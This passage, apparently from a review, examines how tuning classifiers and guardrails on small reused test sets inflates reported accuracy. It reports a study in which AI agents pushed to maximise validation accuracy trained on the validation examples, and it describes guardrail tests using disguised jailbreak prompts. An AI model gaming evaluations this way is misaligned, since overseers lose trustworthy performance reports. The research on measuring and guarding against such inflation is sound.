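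Passing the test is also weak evidence of improvement. Only three of the 31 versions that passed had a statistically significant improvement on either measure, and none did on both. The significance tests account for variation in the chatbot's responses but not for the choice of 100 test pairs. The researchers also used the test results to pick their best versions, so the winner's curse applies to those too. Their "overall winner" cut attack success by 2.96 points, the most of the 31.

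Other kinds of search had different pass rates. When the algorithm could choose any words, even if the text was unreadable, 10 of 11 versions passed. When it adjusted the numbers that represent the words inside the model, 10 of 11 passed, as did 88 of 137 from a rival method of the same kind. These rates don't show that readable text overfits more, because many versions are near-copies of one another. For example, five of the 11 in the numerical search came from the last 25 steps of a single run.

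### Filters for jailbreaks and hate speech

Automatic tuning of safety classifiers goes back at least to *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method called ProTeGi. It uses a language model to identify a prompt's faults from a few errors and rewrite the prompt to correct them. The method scores the rewrites, keeps the best four and repeats the process, for six steps in total.

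Two of the four tasks were safety tasks. One was to detect jailbreaks (attempts to make a chatbot break its own rules) in a set of 452 messages, and the other was to detect hate speech in a set of 997 online comments. For each task, the researchers set aside 50 examples for development and 150 for testing. Across all four tasks, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompt by an average of 15.3%.

The reported score is the highest test-set score among the final four prompts. If the four were equally good and disagreed on 10% of the 150 examples, picking the highest score would overstate accuracy by about 1.9 points, which is too little to explain the average gain. The paper reports test scores throughout, so it shows that tuning helped but not how much the development scores were inflated.

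Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, compared ProTeGi with a method that lets people steer the edits. Sixteen social media users each labelled 200 YouTube comments according to their own preferences. Eight users built a filter for political hate speech, and the other eight built one for comments about food culture. Each user had 20 comments for the first version of the filter, 80 for finding further mistakes and 100 for testing.

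The paper's results table seems to contain an error. It lists an average F1 of 71.0% and an average recall of 50.7% for the initial filters, but at that recall F1 cannot exceed 67.3%, even with perfect precision. The accuracy and F1 columns are probably swapped. If so, three rounds of user-guided edits raised test accuracy from 71.0% to 75.6%, while ProTeGi, starting from the same filters, reached 74.9%.

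Having a person choose the edits therefore made little difference to held-out accuracy, although a language model drafted most of the edits in both cases. The users still rated the edits they had guided as more effective. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few memorable corrections, or the users' own effort, may have shaped that impression.

The study also shows why inflation can be hard to measure. The model had labelled at least half of the 20 initial comments inconsistently across repeated runs. A filter could overfit such comments and still score lower on them than on ordinary ones, so a team comparing the two scores might see no inflation.

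*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026), the study closest to a commercial safety product, tuned three numerical cutoffs, which leave far less room for overfitting than a written policy does. Its system used a model called Jev to estimate the probability that a request was harmful. The system blocked requests with high scores, allowed those with low scores and checked the chatbot's answer to those in between. Choosing the cutoffs on 970 prompts raised the average F1 for harmful and harmless requests from 93.5% to 95.1% on those same prompts. The tuned system also did slightly better there than a simpler filter with one tuned cutoff, but this advantage did not appear consistently on held-out prompts.

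### Policies written without labelled examples

A team can avoid the problem by writing the policy without looking at any labels. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a one-sentence definition, such as "Content that promotes or glorifies violence", and had it search the web and write rules from what it found. They reserved five labelled examples per category for validation and used the rest of a public OpenAI moderation dataset for testing.

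Average F1 across five categories rose from 75.2% with the definitions alone to 79.2% with the resulting policies for a small Llama model, and from 81.0% to 83.1% for a small Qwen model. These gains are smaller than many in the tuning studies, but nobody selected the rules for their scores on the test examples.

Without labels, though, nothing removes bad rules. One web page reported that sex offenders use "I" and "my" less often than the decoys they wrote to, and the model turned this into a rule about the pronouns in sexual messages. A quick test on labelled posts might have shown that the rule was useless.

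Web research also can't reveal an organisation's own conventions. In a second test, Wu and colleagues used advertisements labelled for compliance with a company's policy, and removed or replaced one section of the policy at a time. Averaged over four sections, F1 was 68% without the section, 75% with a version drafted from the web and 85% with the experts' original. The largest gap was on financial claims, where the web-drafted rules scored 60% and the experts' rules 83%. The experts' policy also bans pictures of the inside of a mouth, a rule that a general search about offensive advertising is unlikely to turn up.

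### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these studies measures how much tuning a safety classifier's written policy inflates its reported accuracy. ProTeGi and Promptimizer tuned moderation prompts but reported only test results. Trace2Policy reports all four scores, but for parcel appeals rather than safety classification.

A decisive experiment would use a real moderation policy and several thousand posts, labelled by experts who never see the classifier's decisions. Several policy teams would each receive the same first draft of the policy and their own random golden set of 200 posts, then refine the draft as they usually do. The researchers would then score the first draft and every final policy on the golden sets and on 2,000 posts that no team had seen.

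If the first and final policies disagreed on 10% of posts, the estimate of one team's overstatement would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. Measuring the average overstatement across teams to within one point would therefore take about 22 teams, or more if some teams overfit much more than others. To measure recall with similar precision, the held-out posts would need to include about 300 violations.

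The researchers could also show half the teams the errors and the other half only the scores. This would separate the effect of writing rules for particular posts from the winner's curse, and show whether reading errors leads to a better policy despite the extra inflation. Repeating the experiment with language models as editors would cost little and would show whether the automated results in the previous section apply to human experts.

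## Old test sets compared with fresh ones

Image recognition researchers have tested hundreds of published models on the same few public test sets and used earlier results to plan later models. A safety team is unlikely to reuse its golden set so heavily. Two large studies in 2019 found that results on those public sets were still very informative, so reuse does not always inflate scores badly.

### Rebuilt picture sets

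In the first study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They collected new pictures using the original procedures, then ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, according to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026).

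Researchers attribute most of the fall in accuracy to distribution shift rather than overfitting, because the models' rankings largely held. Distribution shift here means that the new pictures differed somewhat in kind from the old ones, even though the procedure was the same. Overfitting should have hurt later models most, because their builders had seen more results on the old pictures. But *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that newer models that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones.

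Stable rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because reuse could inflate every model's score by a similar amount. The size of the falls is better evidence. If 1,000 equally accurate models disagreed on 10% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, the best one's score would be only 0.7 points too high, according to the winner's curse formula. Reuse would have to inflate scores by far more than that to explain a fall of 10 points.

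### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The second study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), avoided distribution shift. It analysed 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to build the most accurate model. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants receive all the test items without labels and don't know which part each item belongs to. They see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay secret until the end.

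Because the split is random, a systematic gap between public and private scores is good evidence of overfitting to the public part. In 29 of the 34 competitions scored on accuracy, the average gap was within 2 points, and the private average was higher about as often as the public one. Among the top 10% of entries in the four largest competitions, the biggest gaps were about one point. One of those competitions had 24,263 entries and only 3,171 public examples, yet its top entries did slightly better on the private part.

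The study found signs of mild overfitting. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top entries. But even a tiny gap is statistically significant on a test set of 200,000 items, so the study could detect the effect even though it was mild.

The other five accuracy competitions had bigger gaps. In one, the split was not properly random, and in another, the roughly 4,000 test items came from only seven people. The remaining three had a public or private part with 90, 100 or 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers, partly because scores on such small sets are noisy, and suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Treating them as outliers is sensible in a study of large competitions, but the three smallest are the closest in size to a golden set.

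The Kaggle results also roughly match the winner's curse formula's predictions. With 24,532 entries, 59,657 public examples and 10% disagreement, as in another of the largest competitions, the top scorer among equally good entries would score less than 0.4 points too high. With only 200 examples, it would score 6.4 points too high.

### Similar models and many classes

Worst-case theory allows much more inflation than either study found, and researchers have proposed several explanations. Mania and colleagues suggest that models are too similar for repeated testing on the same set to inflate their scores much. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that both models were right or both were wrong on an average of 85% of pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

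This similarity limits how much one model can outscore the others by luck, as it does with rewordings of one policy. By a standard calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures and still be 95% confident that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity roughly quadruples that number. Both figures assume that researchers chose all the models before testing any of them.

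The winner's curse formula already accounts for this protection through the rate of disagreement. Reducing disagreement from 38% to 15%, as in the ImageNet models, reduces inflation by just over a third. Rewordings of a single policy often disagree even less, but the earlier estimates for policies already assume only 10% disagreement, so similarity is no reason to lower them further.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, propose that having many classes is a second protection. With two classes, learning that a label is wrong reveals the right one, but with 1,000 classes it leaves 999 possibilities. They prove that the number of scores an attacker needs to reach a given level of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

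They also designed attacks on ImageNet to see how much inflation was possible in practice. The best attack considered only the two labels that an existing model rated most likely for each picture, which reduced the problem to a choice between two. After 5,000 scores, it had inflated accuracy by about 3 points. Someone tuning a model in good faith is unlikely to do anything so elaborate.

Moderation usually has only two labels, which gives the least protection against overfitting to a reused test set. Extra labels also do little to prevent the ordinary winner's curse, which inflates the best score even when nobody is deliberately attacking the test set. Hu and Tang's classification tasks had 50 or 77 labels, and small selection sets still inflated the scores badly.

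### Tuning on smaller sets

Researchers have recently measured the effect on smaller datasets by tuning *hyperparameters*, the settings that control how a model trains, such as how quickly it adjusts to errors. People choose between settings based on the scores those settings produce, much as a team chooses between versions of a policy.

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models, using eight designs on each of five tasks. In each run, they drew 30 random combinations of settings for one design. They picked the best combination once by its score on a validation set and once by its score on the test set, then compared the test scores of the two picks. If the validation and test sets are equally large, the difference is a good estimate of inflation. The table shows the average difference for each task. The number of examples is the size of the whole pool from which they drew the training,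 validation and test sets.

| Task | Classes | Examples in pool | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 10 | 60,000 | 0.1 |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 2 | 9,594 | 0.6 |
| MRPC (do these sentences mean the same?) | 2 | 4,076 | 1.3 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 10 | 4,000 | 1.1 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2 | 2,767 | 1.8 |

Across individual designs, inflation ranged from 0.08 points on CIFAR-10 to 2.8 on RTE. Pool size doesn't fully explain the pattern. Going from 60,000 examples to 2,767 should multiply inflation by about five, but it rose about fifteenfold. The RTE models were also much less accurate, so there were more answers where one version could beat another by luck.

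Tuning every design on the test set barely changed the rankings. The best design stayed the same on all five tasks, and only two pairs of near-equal designs swapped places. But when the researchers tuned only one design on the test set and the rest on the validation set, 18 of the 40 designs ranked above a better one. A safety team makes the second kind of comparison when it tunes a new policy on the golden set and compares it with an old policy that nobody tuned on those posts. Stable leaderboards therefore don't show that the new policy is better.

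The researchers drew all 30 combinations without looking at earlier scores, so the experiment involved no adaptive reuse. They acknowledge that methods which learn from earlier scores could inflate results more.

In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured how often a search ends up with a worse model than one it had already found, which they call *overtuning*. They used seven collections of published tuning runs. After excluding the 38.5% of runs in which tuning achieved almost no real improvement, about 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, overtuning erased all the real improvement or left the final model worse than the first one tried.

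One collection had almost no overtuning, but in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning. Overtuning was more common in two-class tasks, with less data, and when the search scored each version on a single validation set instead of averaging over several splits.

A run without overtuning can still have a badly inflated score. Schneider and colleagues consider this inflation a side issue, since a search works as long as the scores rank the versions correctly. But it matters to a safety team that reports the score in a launch document.

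The researchers also measured the gap in 14,400 runs that each tried 500 versions on a two-class task. Their statistical model implies that when the search scored versions on only 100 examples, the smallest number used, the winner's measured accuracy was about 3 points too high for the simplest type of classifier and 5 points too high for the type that overfitted most. With 1,000 scoring examples, the figures fall to about 0.5 and 2.5. The true inflation was probably a little higher, because the researchers retrained each winner on more data before testing it.

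### Which conditions resemble a golden set

The favourable results come mostly from large sets, and from people who saw scores rather than labelled errors:

| Evidence | Examples scored | Classes | Feedback | Versions tried | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roelofs and colleagues, largest competitions | 3,171 or more | Varied | Scores | 5,859 to 35,247 | About 1 point or less |
| Fregonara and colleagues | Part of a pool of 2,767 to 60,000 | 2 or 10 | Scores | 30 | 0.1 to 2.8 points |
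| Schneider and colleagues, smallest sets | 100 | 2 | Scores | 500 | About 3 to 5 points |
| Typical golden set | 50 to 200 | Usually 2 | Scores and labelled errors | 5 to 100 | Not measured |

Inflation depends most on the size of the labelled set. The inflation is small with tens of thousands of examples, even after thousands of tuning attempts, but reaches several percentage points with 100 examples. Hu and Tang's results follow the same pattern.

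The number of versions tried matters less, as the winner's curse formula predicts. The likelihood of overtuning rose as a search went on but levelled off before the end. Searches that used earlier scores to choose the next version were slightly more likely to overtune than random searches, but they lost less when they did.

The biggest qualitative difference may be feedback. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave AI agents eight machine learning tasks, each with at least 5,000 validation examples. The agents wrote and revised training code for up to several hundred rounds. When they saw only their validation scores, performance on held-out data kept pace with those scores, and no overfitting appeared. Telling them only whether each new model was the best so far worked just as well.

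The researchers then told the agents to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and let them see the validation examples. In several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. At 38 of the 102 points where they checked progress, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one, often because the agents had trained their models on the validation examples.

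These changes happened at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of access to the examples alone. A team that writes rules from its errors isn't trying to cheat, but it does use the labelled examples to build the classifier, as those agents did and Kaggle entrants could not.

Bertran and colleagues also investigated why the score-only agents did so well. They summarised each agent's method in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent that had never seen validation results. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A method that can be summarised so briefly has little room to overfit, like the short descriptions that Arora and Zhang studied. A list of exceptions written for individual posts is much harder to compress that far. When the researchers ran the same test on the agents that had cheated, the extra validation gains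 disappeared.

### Guardrails on public and novel prompts

Some of the safety classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot, often called *guardrails*, do far worse on new prompts than on old ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones.

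The two groups are not directly comparable. Only ten of the novel prompts were harmless, whereas the study's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were. A guardrail that rarely flags anything will therefore score much better on the public group, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both.

Recall is a fairer comparison. It can be worked out from the published results, apart from some uncertainty about how each guardrail labelled the ten harmless novel prompts:

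| Guardrail | Fall in accuracy (points) | Recall, public prompts | Recall, novel prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 46 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 28 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26 | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard missed far more of the novel prompts, but nearly all of LlamaGuard's drop in score, and most of ShieldGemma's, came from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

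The novel prompts were also harder by design. Public prompts often state a harmful aim openly, such as asking for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. Many of the novel prompts hide the aim behind a professional reason. In one, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database, which a human reviewer might well let through. Young acknowledges that the prompts may favour attacks that seemed likely to succeed.

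Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts, but says the study can't prove it. The difficulty of the prompts seems to matter at least as much as any such training, because error rates varied widely between public datasets. Across all the guardrails, the error rate was 9% to 28% on the harmful categories of JailbreakBench, a set of mostly direct requests, but 57% on a collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023.

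### A reused set of 50 prompts

In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) reused a test set while developing a small guardrail that detects jailbreaks and injected instructions. They scored successive versions on the same 50 prompts, which a language model had generated. They also tried different thresholds, the level of suspicion at which the guardrail flags a prompt, and reported each version's best result on those prompts. Raising the final version's threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased its F1 from about 77% to 92%.

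The final version of GuardNet had an F1 of 71% on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, which the developers call a blind test. That was its best result after they tried different thresholds on those same prompts. Half of the prompts are harmful, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67%. GuardNet wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones.

The 21-point gap is not a clean measure of inflation, because the two sets contain different kinds of prompt. An earlier version, GuardNet-v3, helps to show the difference:

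| | 50 reused prompts | 200 JailbreakBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GuardNet-v3 | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Final version | 92.3% | 71.4% |
| Gain in F1 | 5.1 points | 4.7 points |

The gap was already about 20 points for v3, and the later gain was almost the same on both sets. This suggests that the difference between the sets accounts for much of the gap. Tuning may still have contributed, because v3's score had also benefited from the choice of threshold, and one prompt out of 50 can change F1 by about 2 points.

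Another guardrail in the comparison, protectai-v2, had an F1 of 100% on the 50 prompts but 0% on JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues interpret this as memorisation. A simpler possible explanation is that protectai-v2 detects prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions that take over a chatbot, and a plain request for malware contains none.

A test set is fresh only relative to a particular model and its developers. JailbreakBench, for example, is the unfamiliar test in this study but was one of the familiar public datasets in Young's.

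### Guardrails on unseen policies

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) used a better design in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*. They tested guardrails under a general safety policy like those used in their training, and under an unfamiliar policy for financial services. They also tested the general-purpose model each guardrail was built on. If the financial prompts were simply harder, both the guardrail and its original model should do worse on them.

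| Guardrail | Its F1, familiar → unfamiliar | General model's F1, familiar → unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 84% → 65% | 82% → 81% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 84% → 70% | 84% → 80% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 77% → 65% | 83% → 81% |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 85% → 83% | 83% → 86% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 73% → 58% | 72% → 54% |

In the first three rows, the guardrail lost 12 to 19 points and the general model only 1 to 4. Harder prompts can't explain that difference, so safety training probably fitted the guardrails too closely to the policies they learned from. The smallest Llama Guard is an exception, since its general model lost more points than the guardrail did.

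Liu and colleagues then changed the training by randomly deleting categories from the policy and editing its definitions. They updated the labels to match, so a model had to read the policy to get the answers right. CoPE's training had a similar aim. For a small Llama model, F1 under the financial policy was 71% after ordinary training and 83% after training with Liu's varied policies. For a small Gemma model, the scores were 75% and 80%. Under the familiar policy, all four versions scored 87%.

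A familiar test would have shown no difference between the two kinds of training. However, the model that overfitted here had learned from thousands of labels under one policy. A team that tunes a written policy leaves the model unchanged, so these falls in accuracy don't measure how much the team's edits inflate its reported accuracy.

### Telling the causes apart

A low score on new prompts can have at least four causes, and each needs a different comparison to isolate it:

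| Cause | Useful comparison | Studies that made it |
|---|---|---|
| Training contamination (the model trained on the test items) | Equally hard items from before and after the model's training | None of these |
| Harder prompts | An untuned model on both sets | Liu and colleagues |
| Distribution shift | A random split of one pool against a split by source or date | Fomin (2026) |
| Adaptive reuse | Reused and unused parts of one random split | Roelofs and colleagues |

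*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes a small GPT-2 model that achieved strong leaderboard scores after training on benchmark material, though it had no meaningful ability to generalise. Keeping test items secret prevents this contamination, but *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that adaptive reuse remains a problem even with a hidden test set.

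Distribution shift can also lower scores when nobody has reused a test set. Fomin, whose work Neves and colleagues cite, tested classifiers of malicious prompts on ordinary test splits and on whole datasets left out of training. On a common measure of how well a classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, the ordinary splits overstated performance by up to 8.4 points.

Young's comparison can't isolate any of the four causes, and the GuardNet comparison can't distinguish the effect of reuse from that of a change in the kind of prompt. A safety team can avoid most of this confusion by randomly splitting its own labelled posts before anyone reads them. Difficulty and distribution shift then affect both parts equally, apart from chance, so any systematic gap that appears during tuning comes from the tuning.

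## Human choices that raise the score

Teams often don't decide in advance which posts to count, whose label to use when labellers disagree, which metric to report or when to stop testing. Making any of these decisions after seeing results can raise the reported score, even if the team split the labelled posts randomly and nobody edits the policy.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call such open decisions in psychology experiments *researcher degrees of freedom*. To show how these decisions can produce false findings, they had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an unrelated tune. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that those who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically significant difference. The data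 were real and each statistical method was legitimate, but the researchers had used their freedom to reach the absurd conclusion that hearing a song makes people younger.

By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect, 15,000 for each scenario, and counted how often a researcher with some freedom could find a significant result anyway:

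| What the researcher can decide after seeing data | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people to each group of 20 | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

Frequent checking raises the false-positive rate even more than the table suggests. A researcher who started with 10 people per group, retested after adding one more to each, and stopped at the first significant result (or at 50 people) got a false positive 22.1% of the time.

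Researchers can make these choices without being dishonest. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the right decision, combined with a desire for a particular result. In about 30 psychology articles, they found that researchers who excluded implausibly fast reactions had set the limit at 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among other rules. Each limit is reasonable, so a researcher can sincerely defend whichever one produces the better result.

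Researchers' choices can inflate a result even when they run only one analysis. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) discusses a study reporting that women were three times more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The study combined the two colours, but a pattern in only one of them would also have fitted its theory. It compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Each research team may have run only the analysis that seemed obvious. But if different data would have made a different analysis seem obvious, the usual 5% false-positive rate no longer applies.

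A safety team can easily raise its classifier's score by removing test posts after seeing the results. Suppose the classifier gets six sarcastic posts wrong, and the team removes them because it decides that sarcasm is outside the policy's scope. The team has calculated only one final score and has a sensible reason for the exclusion, but probably nobody would have asked whether sarcasm belonged in the test if the classifier had labelled those posts correctly.

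### Eight choices and 256 evaluations

A team with a finished policy and 200 labelled posts might still face these questions:

1. Should it drop posts on which the experts disagreed?
2. Should it recheck labels that the classifier contradicts?
3. Should it remove near-duplicates?
4. Should it count an "unsure" answer as allowed?
5. Should it give violating and allowed posts equal weight?
6. Should it raise the confidence threshold for flagging a post?
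7. Should it switch to the newer version of the model?
8. Should it label another 50 posts before reporting?

Eight yes-or-no choices make 2⁸, or 256, possible evaluations, but the team can find a flattering one without running them all. Suppose, for simplicity, that the choices work like the 20 useless rules described earlier, each changing the result on four separate posts at random. There is then a 95% chance that at least one of the eight changes would raise the score, and making every change that helps would raise it by 3 points on average. Because the effects add up, the team needs only eight comparisons to find the highest-scoring of the 256.

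Changing the threshold or the model version changes the classifier, so part of the gain may be real, but the other choices change only the measurement. Some of those tend to push the score up, so the even odds in this example understate the inflation.

Dropping contested posts, for example, can raise the score. Take the earlier classifier that was right on 180 of 200 posts, or 90%. Suppose the experts had disagreed about 30 of those posts before settling on a label, and the classifier matched the final label on 18 of them. Without the 30, its accuracy is 162 out of 170, or 95.3%. The team can fairly argue that a contested label is weak evidence of an error, but the classifier will still have to label posts like these when the platform receives them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, warns that removing difficult cases gives an overly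 optimistic picture of how a test performs in use.

The choice of metric can mislead even when every number is correct. If a team planned to report that same classifier's 80% recall, then found a reason to report its 90% accuracy instead, its headline figure would rise by 10 points.

Checking the score early and stopping if the policy passes also makes a high score more likely, because it gives the policy a second chance to be lucky. Suppose a policy is truly 85% accurate, and the team will launch it if it scores at least 90%. On a fixed set of 100 posts, it has about a 10% chance of passing. If the team checks the score after 50 posts, stops if the policy has passed and otherwise continues to 100, the chance rises to about 24%.

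Researchers have even more freedom in choosing prompts and model versions, and *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) notes that they have little general guidance on how to choose. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), two prompts that would both look reasonable in a methods section gave different results when a model called Mistral labelled opinions on abortion. Mistral put the share of texts against abortion at 37.1% with a prompt that emphasised safety and at 53.9% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The correct share was 67.5%.

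### Checking only the disagreements

Golden sets contain mistakes, and it is natural to look for them where the classifier disagrees with the experts. Many of those labels may be wrong, and reviewing the 26 disputed posts takes far less time than reviewing all 200. However, checking just these posts can only raise the classifier's score.

In this invented example, the experts have mislabelled 10 of 200 posts:

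| Experts' original label | Classifier | Posts | Team rechecks them? | Counted as correct before | Counted as correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 170 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

The classifier is truly right on 176 of the 200 posts, or 88%. It matches the original labels on 174, or 87%. The team rechecks the 26 disagreements without error and corrects six labels, which raises the measured accuracy to 90%. This score is too high because the team didn't recheck the four posts on which the experts and the classifier made the same mistake. Correcting all ten wrong labels would have given the true figure of 88%.

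Real reviewers also make mistakes, and a classifier's explanation may persuade them. If they accepted the classifier's label on five of the 20 posts it had mislabelled, measured accuracy would reach 92.5%. Settling each of the 26 disagreements by coin toss would raise it to 93.5% on average.

Medical researchers call this practice *discrepant resolution*, and the FDA advises against using it to calculate a test's accuracy. In the FDA's example, a new test agrees with an older, imperfect one on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A reliable third test agrees with the new test on eight of the nine disputed patients, so revising the older test's results to match the third test raises the agreement to 99.5%. The new test is actually right about 212 patients, or 96.4%, because both tests are wrong about seven patients whom nobody rechecked.

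The FDA says an unbiased estimate requires a reliable check of at least some of the cases where the two tests agree. Researchers can still investigate disagreements if they keep the results separate. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, reported its follow-up of disputed results but did not use it to recalculate the test's performance.

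Some AI researchers take similar care. For *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people reviewed items on which at least one of two AI judges contradicted the benchmark's label, and a sample on which both judges matched it. The reviewers did not see the labels. The paper calls the corrected accuracy "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy". In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), which tests chatbots for social bias, annotators rechecked only the items on which they had disagreed with an AI judge, and they could see its label and reasoning. They accepted many of its labels, and the paper warns readers not to treat the result as an independent measure of agreement.

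One-sided relabelling can also distort a comparison between two policies. If an old policy correctly labelled the four posts that both the experts and the new classifier got wrong, it is still marked wrong on all four, because the team rechecked only the labels that differed from the new classifier's. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) similarly warns that using a model to clean a benchmark's labels may favour models that resemble it.

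### The LLM hacking study

The largest study of how researchers' choices affect language model labelling comes from social science. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in its title for any case in which a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a false conclusion, whether or not the researcher meant it to.

Researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research, such as detecting hate speech or deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They ran 18 models with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and again with the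 labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a false positive when a model's labels showed a significant difference but the human labels did not.

For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination produced a significant one. A dishonest researcher could also have hidden 98.1% of the real differences and reversed the direction of 68.3%. With only the seven best models, the researcher could still have produced 69.7% of the false differences and hidden 68.1% of the real ones.

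The 94.4% figure is partly due to the number of attempts, since every hypothesis had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt. Even if each combination had only a 5% chance of producing a false difference, independently of the others, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the 90 did.

The error rates without any search are more troubling. Averaged over all its prompts, GPT-4o found a difference in 26.3% of the cases where there was none. Where there was a real difference, it missed it in 31.7% of cases and got the direction wrong in 4.3%. Baumann and colleagues give true and false hypotheses equal weight, which makes GPT-4o's overall risk of a wrong conclusion 31%, compared with 50% for the weakest models. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for significance.

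These figures measure false research conclusions rather than classifier accuracy, and the two can differ widely. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 of 96% still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. Suppose two groups write the same number of posts, all of them allowed, and a classifier wrongly flags 4% of one group's posts and none of the other's. The classifier is 98% accurate, but its labels show a difference between the groups that doesn't exist.

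The study is therefore not evidence that a team could rig 94% of safety evaluations. It does apply when a team uses its classifier for research, such as checking whether harassment rose after a product change or whether one community breaks the rules more than another.

The study may overstate the risk with current models. All 18 models are old, and larger models made fewer errors, although the gains were slowing. In one family, the risk fell from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 37% at 8 billion, but only to 32% at 70 billion. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed. This made the test standard more reliable, but a safety team also has to deal with contested posts.

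Other work suggests that the choice of model also matters. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues' study of fourteen published papers, in which switching models often shifted the estimated effects and sometimes reversed their statistical significance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to an analysis in advance and run it on the next model to be released, so they can't choose a prompt for the results it gives.

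### Finding out what the policy means

There is a strong case for changing labels after seeing a classifier's answers. A golden set can help experts work out what a policy means, as well as test the classifier. No written policy settles every case, and experts may not notice a gap until they have to label a difficult post. By then, some of their earlier labels may reflect an interpretation they have abandoned. Scoring the classifier against those labels would penalise it for applying the policy as the experts now understand it.

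The best evidence for this view comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024). They watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's output. In the standard task, a model had picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants graded its answers as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for checks that matched their grades.

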